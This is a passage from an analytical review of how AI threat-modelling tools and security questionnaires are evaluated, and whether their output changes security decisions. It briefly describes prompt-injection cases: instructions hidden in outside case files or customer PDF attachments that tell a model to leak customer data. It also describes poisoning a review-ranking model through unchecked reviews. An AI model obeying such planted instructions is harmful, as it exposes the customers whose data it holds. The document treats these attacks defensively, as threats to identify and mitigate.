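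Four of the seven participants therefore succeeded, although von der Assen and colleagues conclude more generously that participants "effectively identified all potential threats". The paper doesn't report how many threats the other three missed, so they could have missed a few or many.

The pharmacist's success is the most encouraging result for anyone designing a tool for non-experts. It is also puzzling, because the pharmacist reported difficulty identifying the platform's assets, and every later step depends on that one. One explanation is that the coverage measure doesn't penalise irrelevant threats. ThreatFinderAI's catalogue contains 96 threats, including all 44 that the experts found, so a participant who drew every asset and kept every suggestion would have found all 44, along with 52 that the experts hadn't listed. Von der Assen and colleagues mention that users still have to discard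 less relevant threats, but don't report how many irrelevant ones each participant kept.

Some of the 52 may be real threats that the experts overlooked. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the experts' model is complete. The same four experts also judged the participants' work, so they could easily have repeated any oversight in the original model when marking.

All seven participants said they were confident that they understood the architecture and the scenario, including the three who didn't find everything. Usability scores averaged about 71 for the four who found everything and 50 for the other three. Those three may have missed threats because they struggled with the tool, but with seven participants the difference could also be chance.

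Von der Assen and colleagues also tried ThreatFinderAI at a legal advisory company, which was considering a large language model that would draft objection letters from customer records and case files. The trial shows how a user can lose threats while shortening a list. The goal was to keep customer data confidential, and the software reduced ten assets to four on that basis. The architect using it then concentrated on customer information. The software suggested six threats to that asset, and the architect excluded those that arise during model development.

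The three remaining threats were that sensitive data could leak through the prompt, appear in the output, or be stolen from the customer database. Prompt injection is not among them, although the case files come from an outside service and could contain instructions to reveal a customer's details. The architect had not analysed the case files further because their loss wouldn't directly harm the company. Someone who asked only which data need protection would make the same mistake with the shop's support assistant, where the danger comes from text that strangers write.

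### Matching generated threats with published ones

Grofsky (2025) replaced the human judges with a measure of text similarity. His tool, AegisShield, asks set questions about a system and gives the answers to GPT-4o, along with recent information about threats and software vulnerabilities. The model then writes three threats for each of the six types in Microsoft's long-established STRIDE scheme: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege.

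The comparison used 15 published case studies, mostly of conventional systems in fields such as healthcare, energy and manufacturing. The case studies included 243 threats in total. Grofsky extracted the answers to AegisShield's questions from each case study and ran the tool 30 times per case, which produced 8,100 threats.

Software then converted each threat into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means that two texts have the same meaning. Grofsky compared each of the 243 published threats with only the 90 generated threats of the same type, making 21,870 comparisons. The average score was 0.51, and 1,594 comparisons (7.3%) scored at least 0.7, which counted as a match.

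Grofsky counted a run as successful if at least one of its 18 threats matched at least one published threat. By this measure, 397 of the 450 runs (88%) succeeded. In 14 of the 15 cases, the success rate was significantly above the target of 50%.

This standard is very easy to meet. One case study contains 32 threats, so a run could miss 31 of them and still succeed. The average run made about 49 comparisons and needed only one match. The results don't include coverage, which is the share of the 243 published threats that a typical run matched.

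A high similarity score also doesn't show that two texts describe the same threat. "An attacker poses as a buyer to post reviews" and "an attacker poses as a moderator to delete reviews" are both spoofing and share much of their wording, but the shop would need a different defence against each. Grofsky tried several similarity models and kept the one whose scores seemed most reliable, because another missed obvious matches and a third gave high scores to unrelated threats. That was sensible, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of model. Comparing the threats generated for one system with those published for another would have been a useful control. If the spoofing threats generated for a drone matched those published for a hospital as well as those published for the drone, the scores would reflect the threat type and not the system.

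Grofsky also tested whether better descriptions led to closer matches. He rated each case study from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, such as how clearly it described the system, its data and its means of authentication. The correlation between the total rating and the average similarity was −0.13, which gives no evidence that more detailed answers to a questionnaire would lead to closer matches.

The two strongest correlations for individual criteria, both −0.42, link worse results to clearer information about the type of application and about whether the system faces the internet. Both depend on a single case, a voice application with vaguer information and the highest average similarity, because the other 14 cases have the top rating on both criteria. The other criteria varied more, but 15 cases are too few to show whether detail helps.

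Grofsky also reports that AegisShield linked 85.4% of its threats to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. This figure counts every linked threat, whether or not the entry was the right one, so it does not measure accuracy.

### Testing on systems with known flaws

Security trainers build some applications with deliberate flaws so that students can practise finding them. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) used two of these to test threat modelling tools. In the test, AzureGoat, a web application that runs in the cloud, has seven known flaws. VulnBank, an imitation bank, has 63, including ten in its AI customer support.

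The researchers compared ThreMoLIA, a drafting tool that some of them had proposed earlier, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool. Both tools received the architecture, a data flow diagram and a description, but not the list of flaws. ThreMoLIA used GPT-5 and ran three times in each configuration. In some VulnBank configurations, it received extra project documentation in one or two stages. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

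| Application | Tool and information | Flaws covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 | 57.1% |
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 | 55.6% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, no extra documentation | 46 of 63 | 73.0% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, one stage of documentation | 54 of 63 | 85.7% |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, two stages of documentation | 52 of 63 | 82.5% |
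| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, the last two results merged | 58 of 63 | 92.1% |

Adamov and colleagues combine the best results and report overall coverage of 92.9% for ThreMoLIA and 55.7% for Microsoft's tool. The fairer comparison for VulnBank is 46 flaws to 35, because ThreMoLIA had no extra documentation in that configuration. The merged result also has an unfair advantage, because adding a second list of threats can only raise coverage.

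Microsoft's tool missed all ten AI flaws, while the best ThreMoLIA configurations found all ten. The merged ThreMoLIA result also covers more of the other 53 flaws, with 48 (91%) compared to 35 (66%) for Microsoft's tool.

This is the only one of the four evaluations that measures results against facts about a system. A flaw in a bank's login page exists whether or not an expert thought of it. Someone must still judge whether a general threat, such as "an attacker gains access to another user's data", covers a specific programming error. A generous expert could raise the score considerably, and the team that developed ThreMoLIA ran the comparison.

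The study doesn't penalise useless threats or report how many threats each tool listed. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, because there is no upper limit to the number of valid threats. That is reasonable for a designer who wants to prevent future flaws, but an unlimited list makes it hard for the shop's product owner to choose what to fix this month. In the trial of Auspex at JPMorgan Chase, experts rejected about a third of the threats.

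Both applications are also public, so GPT-5 may have learned about their flaws in training. Adamov and colleagues changed the applications' names before the test, which helps, but a model might still recognise the designs. The same concern applies to Grofsky's comparison, because GPT-4o could have been trained on the published case studies.

Finally, deliberately vulnerable applications aren't typical, because their makers fill them with well-known flaws. A tool that listed every common flaw for every system would do very well on them. The shop's system may have only two serious weaknesses, one of which depends on an unusual decision about which reviews to use for training.

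### Which results apply to questionnaires

FRAME's trials are directly relevant because FRAME is a questionnaire, but they use the weakest standards for judging accuracy. The other three studies, which test different kinds of tool, use stronger standards or larger samples of threats.

ThreatFinderAI's method is the closest to a questionnaire's, so the study provides some evidence that people without security training can select relevant threats from a prepared catalogue. But the participants didn't work on the healthcare platform, and the researchers gave them a description of it. Someone answering a questionnaire has to supply those facts themselves, so the study doesn't test the step where the shop's product owner would make the mistake about training data.

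AegisShield starts with questions, but one researcher answered them from published papers. A language model then generates the threats and can write about anything, while FRAME can return only the 78 attacks in its table. The similarity scores and the success rate therefore cannot be used to estimate how accurate FRAME or a similar form is.

For the same reason, the coverage figures for ThreMoLIA don't transfer. Its results also vary between configurations. The configuration with one stage of documentation found 54 flaws and the one with two stages found 52. Together they found 58, of which six were found only by the first and four only by the second. A questionnaire with fixed rules gives the same result whenever the answers are the same, although respondents may answer differently.

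The failure of Microsoft's tool on the ten AI flaws generalises to other tools. Von der Assen and colleagues had already observed that popular threat modelling tools, including Microsoft's, had no focus on AI. FRAME's fixed catalogue has a similar gap because it omits prompt injection.

ThreMoLIA's improvement from 46 to 54 flaws also modestly supports collecting more facts about a system. It is better evidence on this point than Grofsky's correlations, because Adamov and colleagues varied the information about one application instead of comparing 15 different ones. But coverage fell slightly when they added more documentation, and the extra information may just have made the lists longer.

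The method would suit questionnaires well. Researchers could build two copies of the shop's system that differ only in that the first retrains its model on unchecked reviews and the second never retrains it. A different developer for each copy, who knows how that copy works, would complete the questionnaire. A good questionnaire would identify poisoning as a threat only to the first copy, whereas a generic list would wrongly include it for the second as well. With a dozen such differences, the researchers could calculate precision as well as coverage.

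They could also trace each error to its cause, because they would know the correct answer to every factual question. If the tool missed poisoning, they could correct the developer's answers and run the tool again. If poisoning then appeared, the designers would need to improve the question, and if it didn't, the rules or the scoring.

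## Whether tailored threat models improve security decisions

A shop that completes a threat modelling questionnaire wants a safer system, and an accurate list of threats doesn't make the system safer until someone acts on it. The case for tailored threat models rests on five premises:

1. Respondents answer the questions accurately.
2. The answers pick out the threats that matter.
3. The resulting list is more useful than a generic one.
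4. Someone changes a design, a control or a budget because of the list.
5. The change reduces harm at an acceptable cost.

All five have to hold. If each held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). As earlier sections explained, the evidence on the accuracy of the answers and the resulting lists is mixed. Even a perfectly accurate list might be no better than a free one from the internet, or might go unread.

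### Tailored and generic lists

Suppose a generic catalogue contains 40 threats, four of which are relevant to the shop, and a tailored list contains three of those four. The team has time to examine ten threats.

| What the team examines | Threats examined | Relevant threats found | Chance of examining the fourth relevant threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten random picks from the catalogue | 10 | 1 on average | 25% |
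| The tailored list | 10 | 3 | 0% |
| The whole catalogue | 40 | 4 | 100% |

The tailored list includes three times as many relevant threats as a random selection, which includes none about 30% of the time. But a team that relies on the tailored list will never examine the fourth threat.

How much this matters depends on how much harm the fourth threat could do. Suppose each of the three listed threats would cost the shop £20,000, the fourth would cost £H, and the team fixes every relevant threat it examines. The tailored list then saves £60,000, and random picks save an average of £(60,000 + H)/4. Random picks save more if H is above 180,000, which is nine times the cost of each listed threat. So a questionnaire that reliably finds ordinary threats can save less than random picks if it misses a much more costly one.

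If the team replaced two irrelevant entries on its tailored list with random picks from the other 32 threats, it would have only a 1 in 16 chance of finding the fourth. It would do better to check why the software excluded those threats.

Real teams start with the attacks that everyone talks about rather than picking at random, and it can be hard to improve on a short generic list of these. In FRAME's trials, a fixed list of five attacks, chosen with hindsight, would have matched two-thirds of the supposedly tailored entries.

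The study that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues ran at a small company allows a more direct comparison. They checked the results of three threat modelling methods against the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a generic list of risk categories, nine of which applied to the company's system. A developer who spent half an hour reading the list would have come across all nine. ThreatFinderAI and ADMIn each identified threats in four of them, and the AI-as-a-Service framework did so in three. All three methods missed supply chain vulnerabilities, even though the company gets its language models from an outside provider.

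This comparison favours the generic list, because the list was also the standard for judging the results. The three methods also located threats in particular parts of the system, such as the process that reads PDF attachments from customers' emails, and the Top 10 can't do this. A developer can act on "a PDF could contain instructions for the model" more easily than on "prompt injection". The best use of a questionnaire may therefore be to apply a short generic list to one system and explain why any entries don't apply.

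Tang and colleagues compared RiskLens, their tool for finding relevant AI incidents, with a simpler method that ranks incidents only by how closely their text resembles the product's description. GPT-4o judged pairs of incidents without being told which method had selected each one, and picked the RiskLens incident in 212 of 246 comparisons (86.2%). In a later test on 150 newer products, it picked the RiskLens incident for 128 (85.3%).

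These percentages are high, but both methods tailor their results to the product, so the test doesn't show that tailoring beats a fixed list. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores that Tang and colleagues used to train RiskLens, so its preference for RiskLens's results is unsurprising. One of the researchers also judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86%. This supports GPT-4o's judgement of relevance, but a relevant incident may still not change what anyone does.

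Research on ordinary security suggests that considering risk early affects which threats people find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who used the "risk-first" technique found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether attacks were feasible. Those who used the "risk-last" technique found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished early. This supports the idea behind a ranked list, that people with limited time should spend it on the worst threats. But the participants worked out the priorities themselves, which may have helped them find the threats, and a team given a finished ranking skips that work.

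### Ratings of AI tools are not evidence of decisions

None of the evaluations of FRAME, ThreatFinderAI, AegisShield, ThreMoLIA or RiskLens followed teams to see what they changed afterwards. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues wrote in 2026 that evaluations of threat modelling methods for AI remained limited, especially in real companies. *Threat Modeling of ML-intensive Systems* (Jedrzejewski, 2024) is a plan to develop and evaluate a technique for people who aren't security experts, and it has no results.

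These studies offer mostly opinion. The seven developers in the small company rated ThreatFinderAI highest on all seven survey questions, including whether it provided clear actions and how much effort regular use would take. But the developers had never used it, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues rightly describe the ratings as first impressions, not evidence of adoption.

RiskLens comes a little closer to measuring decisions, because its 21 participants revised a plan for assessing risk. On average, they rated the statement that their approach had changed meaningfully at 3.81, and their willingness to recommend the tool to colleagues at 4.05. But nobody had to spend money, delay a launch or persuade a manager, and people can like a tool and improve a diagram without changing the product they ship.

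The law firm that tried ThreatFinderAI was deciding whether to let a language model draft objection letters. Von der Assen and colleagues report that the firm considered it feasible to anonymise customers' data automatically, log the model's inputs and outputs, and have someone review each letter. They don't report whether the firm did any of this, or whether it would have done so without the threat model, though a lawyer would probably have read each letter before sending it anyway.

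### What happened in New York

The most informative study of security decisions comes from ordinary computer security. For *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced threat modelling in 2017 to New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems and hadn't used threat modelling before.

The researchers taught Center of Gravity, a method from military planning. Participants start with their objective and list the assets that support it. They identify the asset on which all the others depend, work out what could stop it working and who could exploit that, and then write a defence plan. Each participant had an hour of group training and an hour alone with an interviewer, in which they applied the method to their own job. On average, they produced a plan in less than 37 minutes.

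The 25 participants proposed 147 defensive measures. They reported that 33% were new, 31% improved on existing defences, and 36% were already in place. Two senior leaders judged 24 of the 25 plans likely to address the threats the participants had identified. The researchers had included a fictitious plan to check that the leaders were paying attention, and both leaders rejected it.

Thirty days later, 21 participants said they had put at least one of their measures into practice. After 120 days, the organisation had introduced eight new categories of control, and the researchers used its records to measure the effect of three:

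| New control | What the records showed in 120 days |
|---|---|
| A second login step for 80 accounts | Stopped attempts to hijack five accounts with special privileges |
| 1,331 sensors on computers that nobody had monitored | Detected 541 intrusion attempts, 59 of them critical |
| A 24-hour trial that rewarded outside researchers for finding flaws | Found three unknown vulnerabilities in a public web server |

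This is far better evidence than a satisfaction survey. The five accounts are particularly convincing, because the attackers failed at the second login step, which didn't exist before the study. The sensor results are harder to interpret, because some of the 541 attempts may have come from infections that predated the sensors, and detecting an attempt isn't the same as preventing a loss. However, the engineer in charge thought that any of the attempts could have led to a successful attack.

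The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. The organisation might have adopted a second login step that year anyway, or after any two-hour discussion about security. Participants were volunteers and made up 37% of the workforce, so the people most interested in the method were probably more likely to take part. According to the invitation, the organisation would apply the findings directly, and leaders who have agreed to that have a reason to follow through.

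The participants weren't typical respondents to an AI questionnaire either. They averaged 14.7 years of experience in IT and security, and most of them defended systems for a living. Still, Stevens and colleagues found no significant advantage for any role, level of education or amount of experience. One participant, an administrative assistant, identified problems that could arise from everyone having access to a wiki and a shared drive.

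The results also complicate the case for tailoring. A second login step is generic advice that any security checklist would have included, yet these accounts lacked one even though the organisation already followed federal, state and local standards. The staff probably needed a reason to apply familiar advice to a specific group of accounts, and threat modelling gave them that reason. If so, much of the benefit may come from making people think about their own system, and a questionnaire that leaves them less to work out could lose some of it.

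### Why people don't act on a threat model

Five of the New York participants hadn't brought threat modelling into their routine after 30 days. Four said they were too busy with urgent tasks, and one wanted more training. These were security staff whose leaders supported the project, so developers with a product to launch will presumably have even less time.

Vague plans were another obstacle. The leaders considered nine of the 25 plans too vague to implement. One of them consisted of three measures: a tested backup system, "better change control" and "better roll back procedures". These addressed real weaknesses, but the last two were not specific enough for anyone to start work on. Many threat modelling questionnaires give advice at about this level of detail.

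Much of the New York project's success may have depended on how participants used their plans. Within a week, six of them had turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities, with work divided into two-week periods. Leaders later moved the board into project management software and used it to track progress.

The developers in the small company asked for much the same thing. They wanted each result to go into their task tracker with a clear owner, and they also wanted templates and a short training session. One said a link to the task tracker "would make a huge difference".

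Ownership is likely to be a bigger problem for AI systems because several teams control different parts of them. Suppose the shop's tailored list puts poisoning first. The data scientist could stop the model from learning from unchecked reviews, but the product owner wants it to pick up new products quickly, and the moderators report to someone else. The security engineer may see poisoning as a data quality problem. All four can agree with the list and still consider the problem someone else's job, as some of the practitioners Bieringer and colleagues interviewed did.

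A questionnaire can help by asking who is able to change each thing it covers. The results could then include a task such as "exclude reviews from accounts less than 30 days old from the training data", with the data scientist's name and a date. Whoever assigns the task should have the authority to give the data scientist time to do it.

### Cyber Essentials and the problem of who takes part

Many more organisations have completed questionnaires for Cyber Essentials, a UK government certification scheme. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself against five kinds of control: firewalls, secure configuration, user access, malware protection, and security updates. A certification company reviews the answers. The checklist is generic, so the scheme can show whether completing a form leads people to improve their security, but not whether tailoring helps.

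The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one. Of the first group, 76% said they had taken further steps beyond the five controls, and 85% said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks. But they also thought they would very likely have introduced the controls without the scheme. If they are right, certification changed less than their other answers suggest. Pye Tait suspects they were overconfident, and some users said in interviews that certification had revealed gaps they had not known about.

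The evaluation didn't measure whether certified organisations suffered fewer attacks, because attacks can be rare and victims may not disclose them. The samples also weren't equivalent, because certification companies passed the survey link to organisations they had assessed, while most of the uncertified organisations answered by phone, at a response rate of 6%. A common reason for refusing was a lack of confidence in talking about cyber security. The uncertified organisations that did answer were therefore probably more confident than average, which may partly explain why they rated their understanding about as highly as the certified ones did.

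Insurance claims are a more objective measure. Pye Tait cites a figure from the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same policy. The NCSC later reported that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim. The provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate supplied that second figure, and it has an interest in the scheme's success.

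Ministers have treated the 92% figure as conclusive. In the UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister said the government could now prove the scheme's value. The minister also claimed that organisations have fewer incidents through their suppliers if they require those suppliers to be certified. The survey that the government published the same day gives little support for this, since only 8% of users had noticed such a reduction and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

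The UK government later said in a press release that certified organisations made 92% fewer insurance claims, "proving it works". The figure is informative only if it compares rates of claims, and the NCSC's wording suggests that the insurer did compare rates. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* notes that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations had a certificate, so certified organisations would make fewer claims in total even if certification had no effect.

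Even a true difference in rates can arise without any benefit from the scheme. Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms have a 5% chance, whether or not they have a certificate. If 90% of certified firms are careful, but only 30% of the others are, the rates work out as follows:

- certified firms: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%
- other firms: 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%

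Certified firms would be 63% less likely to claim, although the certificate had no effect. Selection alone could produce a 92% gap only if careless firms were at least 12.5 times as likely to claim as careful ones. That is a large difference, so the scheme probably has some effect, but the published figures don't show how much of the 92% gap it explains.

The main reason for getting certified, which 35% of users gave, was that government contracts required it. That counts against this explanation, because a firm that gets a certificate to win a contract isn't necessarily careful. But firms that win government contracts may differ from others in many ways, such as having staff who can deal with the paperwork.

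### Insurers' questionnaires and claims

Insurers and brokers have also compared answers to security questionnaires with later losses. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* pairs the company's claims records with hundreds of answers from each organisation. The questions focus on 12 key controls, and the claims come from the United States, according to Guy Carpenter (2023), Marsh McLennan's reinsurance broker. Marsh McLennan used the correlations to give each control a "signal strength", which it describes as the control's impact on the likelihood of an incident.

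A later Marsh McLennan report found that organisations which regularly rehearse their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, according to Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan Research Finds Cyber Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Likelihood*. TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan* (2025) presented this correlation as an effect in its headline, "Incident Response Cuts Cyber Risk 13%", but the correlation doesn't show that rehearsals caused the difference. Rehearsals mainly prepare people for what to do after a breach, though they may help staff to stop a small incident from becoming serious. It seems at least as likely that the difference arises because organisations with time for rehearsals also install updates promptly.

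Marsh McLennan arranges insurance, so it has a commercial interest in these findings. The data come from Marsh's *Cyber Self-Assessment*, a questionnaire that also speeds up insurance applications. That gives respondents a reason to overstate their controls, since their answers can affect whether they get cover and what they pay. Overstated answers would tend to make good controls look less effective than they are, because some organisations that claimed to have them didn't.

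Slides from a meeting of the US insurance regulators' association, NAIC (2024), list several other studies that relate claims to questionnaires or to outside scans of an organisation's systems. Most come from insurers and brokers, who have data that nobody else has, so their findings are worth reading. But questionnaires about ordinary controls can't show whether listing the possible attacks on a machine learning model leads to fewer such attacks.

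### False reassurance and answers for an auditor

A threat model can also make security worse. If the shop's tailored list omits a serious threat, the team may be less alert to that threat than it would have been with no list. The team couldn't rely on its own confidence to detect the omission, since ThreatFinderAI participants who missed threats still felt they understood the system.

The evidence from Cyber Essentials on false reassurance is mixed. Certified organisations rated their concern about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those that had never been certified. The certificate therefore doesn't seem to have made them complacent, although organisations that were already worried may have been more likely to get certified. But 91% said it had increased their confidence that they were protected from common attacks. Greater concern and greater confidence may both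 be reasonable, since an organisation can become more aware of the threat and also better protected against it.

The risk is greater when the respondent answers to satisfy someone else. Suppose an insurer offers the shop a discount if it validates its training data thoroughly. The product owner knows that a moderator looks at only some of the reviews, but still chooses "extensive". On a control checklist, this answer hides a gap from the insurer. In a questionnaire like FRAME, it also lowers the score for poisoning, so the shop underestimates that risk and spends its time on other attacks.

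An organisation can formally comply with a standard and still have basic security gaps, even when nobody exaggerates. A New York participant said that "compliance is only as good as your last assessment." Pye Tait surveyed 53 organisations that were certified under ISO 27001, an international security standard, but not under Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of its five basic controls.

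A great advantage of outside pressure is that it gets people to complete the form. Cyber Essentials grew from 500 certificates a month in January 2017 to more than 3,500 in February 2024, mainly because government contracts required them. A voluntary questionnaire about attacks on AI might attract only the teams that need it least.

A company can get some of both benefits by keeping two records. The first is a candid threat model for the team, in which "don't know" and "we don't do this" carry no penalty. The second is a statement for buyers, insurers or auditors, with evidence for each control. Testing is a better way to satisfy these outsiders than a more persuasive answer. Cyber Essentials Plus, the stricter level of Cyber Essentials, requires an independent tester to check the controls, and about a third of certified organisations have it.

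### What an acceptable cost would be

The New York training took two hours per person, or 50 hours for all 25 participants, plus the time they spent on surveys. That is little staff time for an organisation that then blocked attempts to hijack five important accounts. But the organisation also had to pay for 1,331 sensors and the staff to respond to their alerts. Stevens and colleagues don't report those costs, so readers can't calculate the cost of each prevented attack.

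Defending an AI system may also make the product worse. If the shop stops retraining its model on new reviews, it blocks the main route for poisoning, but the model may then misjudge reviews of new products. A threat model that leads to this change has influenced a decision, but whether the decision was good depends on how likely the attack was and how much the shop's buyers value an up-to-date ranking.

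Loss estimates can help with this choice, but they are easy to misread. At the law firm, the experts estimated that a leak could drive customers away zero to five times in ten years and cost CHF 100,000 to 500,000 each time. ThreatFinderAI's simulation gave an expected loss of about CHF 1.8 million, which von der Assen and colleagues describe as annualised. But five leaks at the highest estimated cost would total CHF 2.5 million over the decade, or 250,000 a year, so the 1.8 million makes sense only as a ten-year total. A firm that read it as a yearly loss could easily approve a control that costs several times more than the harm it prevents.

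### A trial that could settle the question

A randomised trial could test the effect on decisions directly. Researchers would build a working copy of a system such as the shop's review ranking and plant several flaws in it. For example, the model might learn from unchecked reviews, accounts might have no limit on posts, and a forgotten page might reveal exact scores. Each team would get the same system and documents, and two days to improve the system. That isn't enough time to fix everything, so each team would have to choose what to fix.

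The researchers would assign teams at random to one of three groups:

| Group | What the team does first | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored list | Completes the questionnaire | Ten threats selected from its answers |
| Generic list | Completes the same questionnaire | Ten common threats, the same for every team |
| No aid | Studies the system for the same length of time | Nothing |

The teams with the generic list also have to complete the questionnaire, because the questions alone may prompt people to notice flaws. If only the teams with the tailored list answered them, nobody could tell whether the list or the questions had helped. Both lists should have the same length and style and describe threats in terms of the shop's reviews, so that they differ only in how the threats were chosen.

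Security testers who don't know which group a team was in would then attack each finished system. The main result would be the share of teams that fixed the worst flaw. The researchers should identify that flaw before the trial by measuring how much damage attackers can do with each one. If they used the questionnaire's risk score instead, they would be testing whether teams follow the questionnaire.

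The number of teams depends on the size of the effect that the researchers want to detect. Suppose 40% of teams with a generic list fix the worst flaw, and they want to know whether a tailored list raises this to 60%. With the usual 5% two-sided test and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size), the calculation for each group is:

n = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 97

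Here 0.5 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for the test and the power. Three groups of 97 make 291 teams. If the researchers compared all three pairs of groups and used a stricter test to account for the extra comparisons, they would need about 130 teams per group. They would need 388 per group to detect a smaller rise, from 40% to 50%, under the original test.

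The existing studies are too small to answer the question. Even the New York study had only 25 participants, and those were individuals, not teams. A trial with 291 teams would be expensive. Using student teams, or having each team work on two different systems, could reduce the cost. But students don't face pressure from managers to launch on time, and a team that has used a tailored list may remember it when working on the second system.

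The teams should answer the questions themselves, using the system and its documents, so that their mistakes affect the results as they would in practice. The trial should also record the time spent, any harmless features that teams removed, and any damage to ranking quality, because a team could otherwise get a perfect score by switching the model off.

At least one planted flaw should be a kind the questionnaire doesn't cover. If teams with a tailored list fixed that flaw less often than teams with no aid, the list would have drawn their attention away from a real danger. The researchers would then have to weigh this loss against the other flaws the list helped teams fix.
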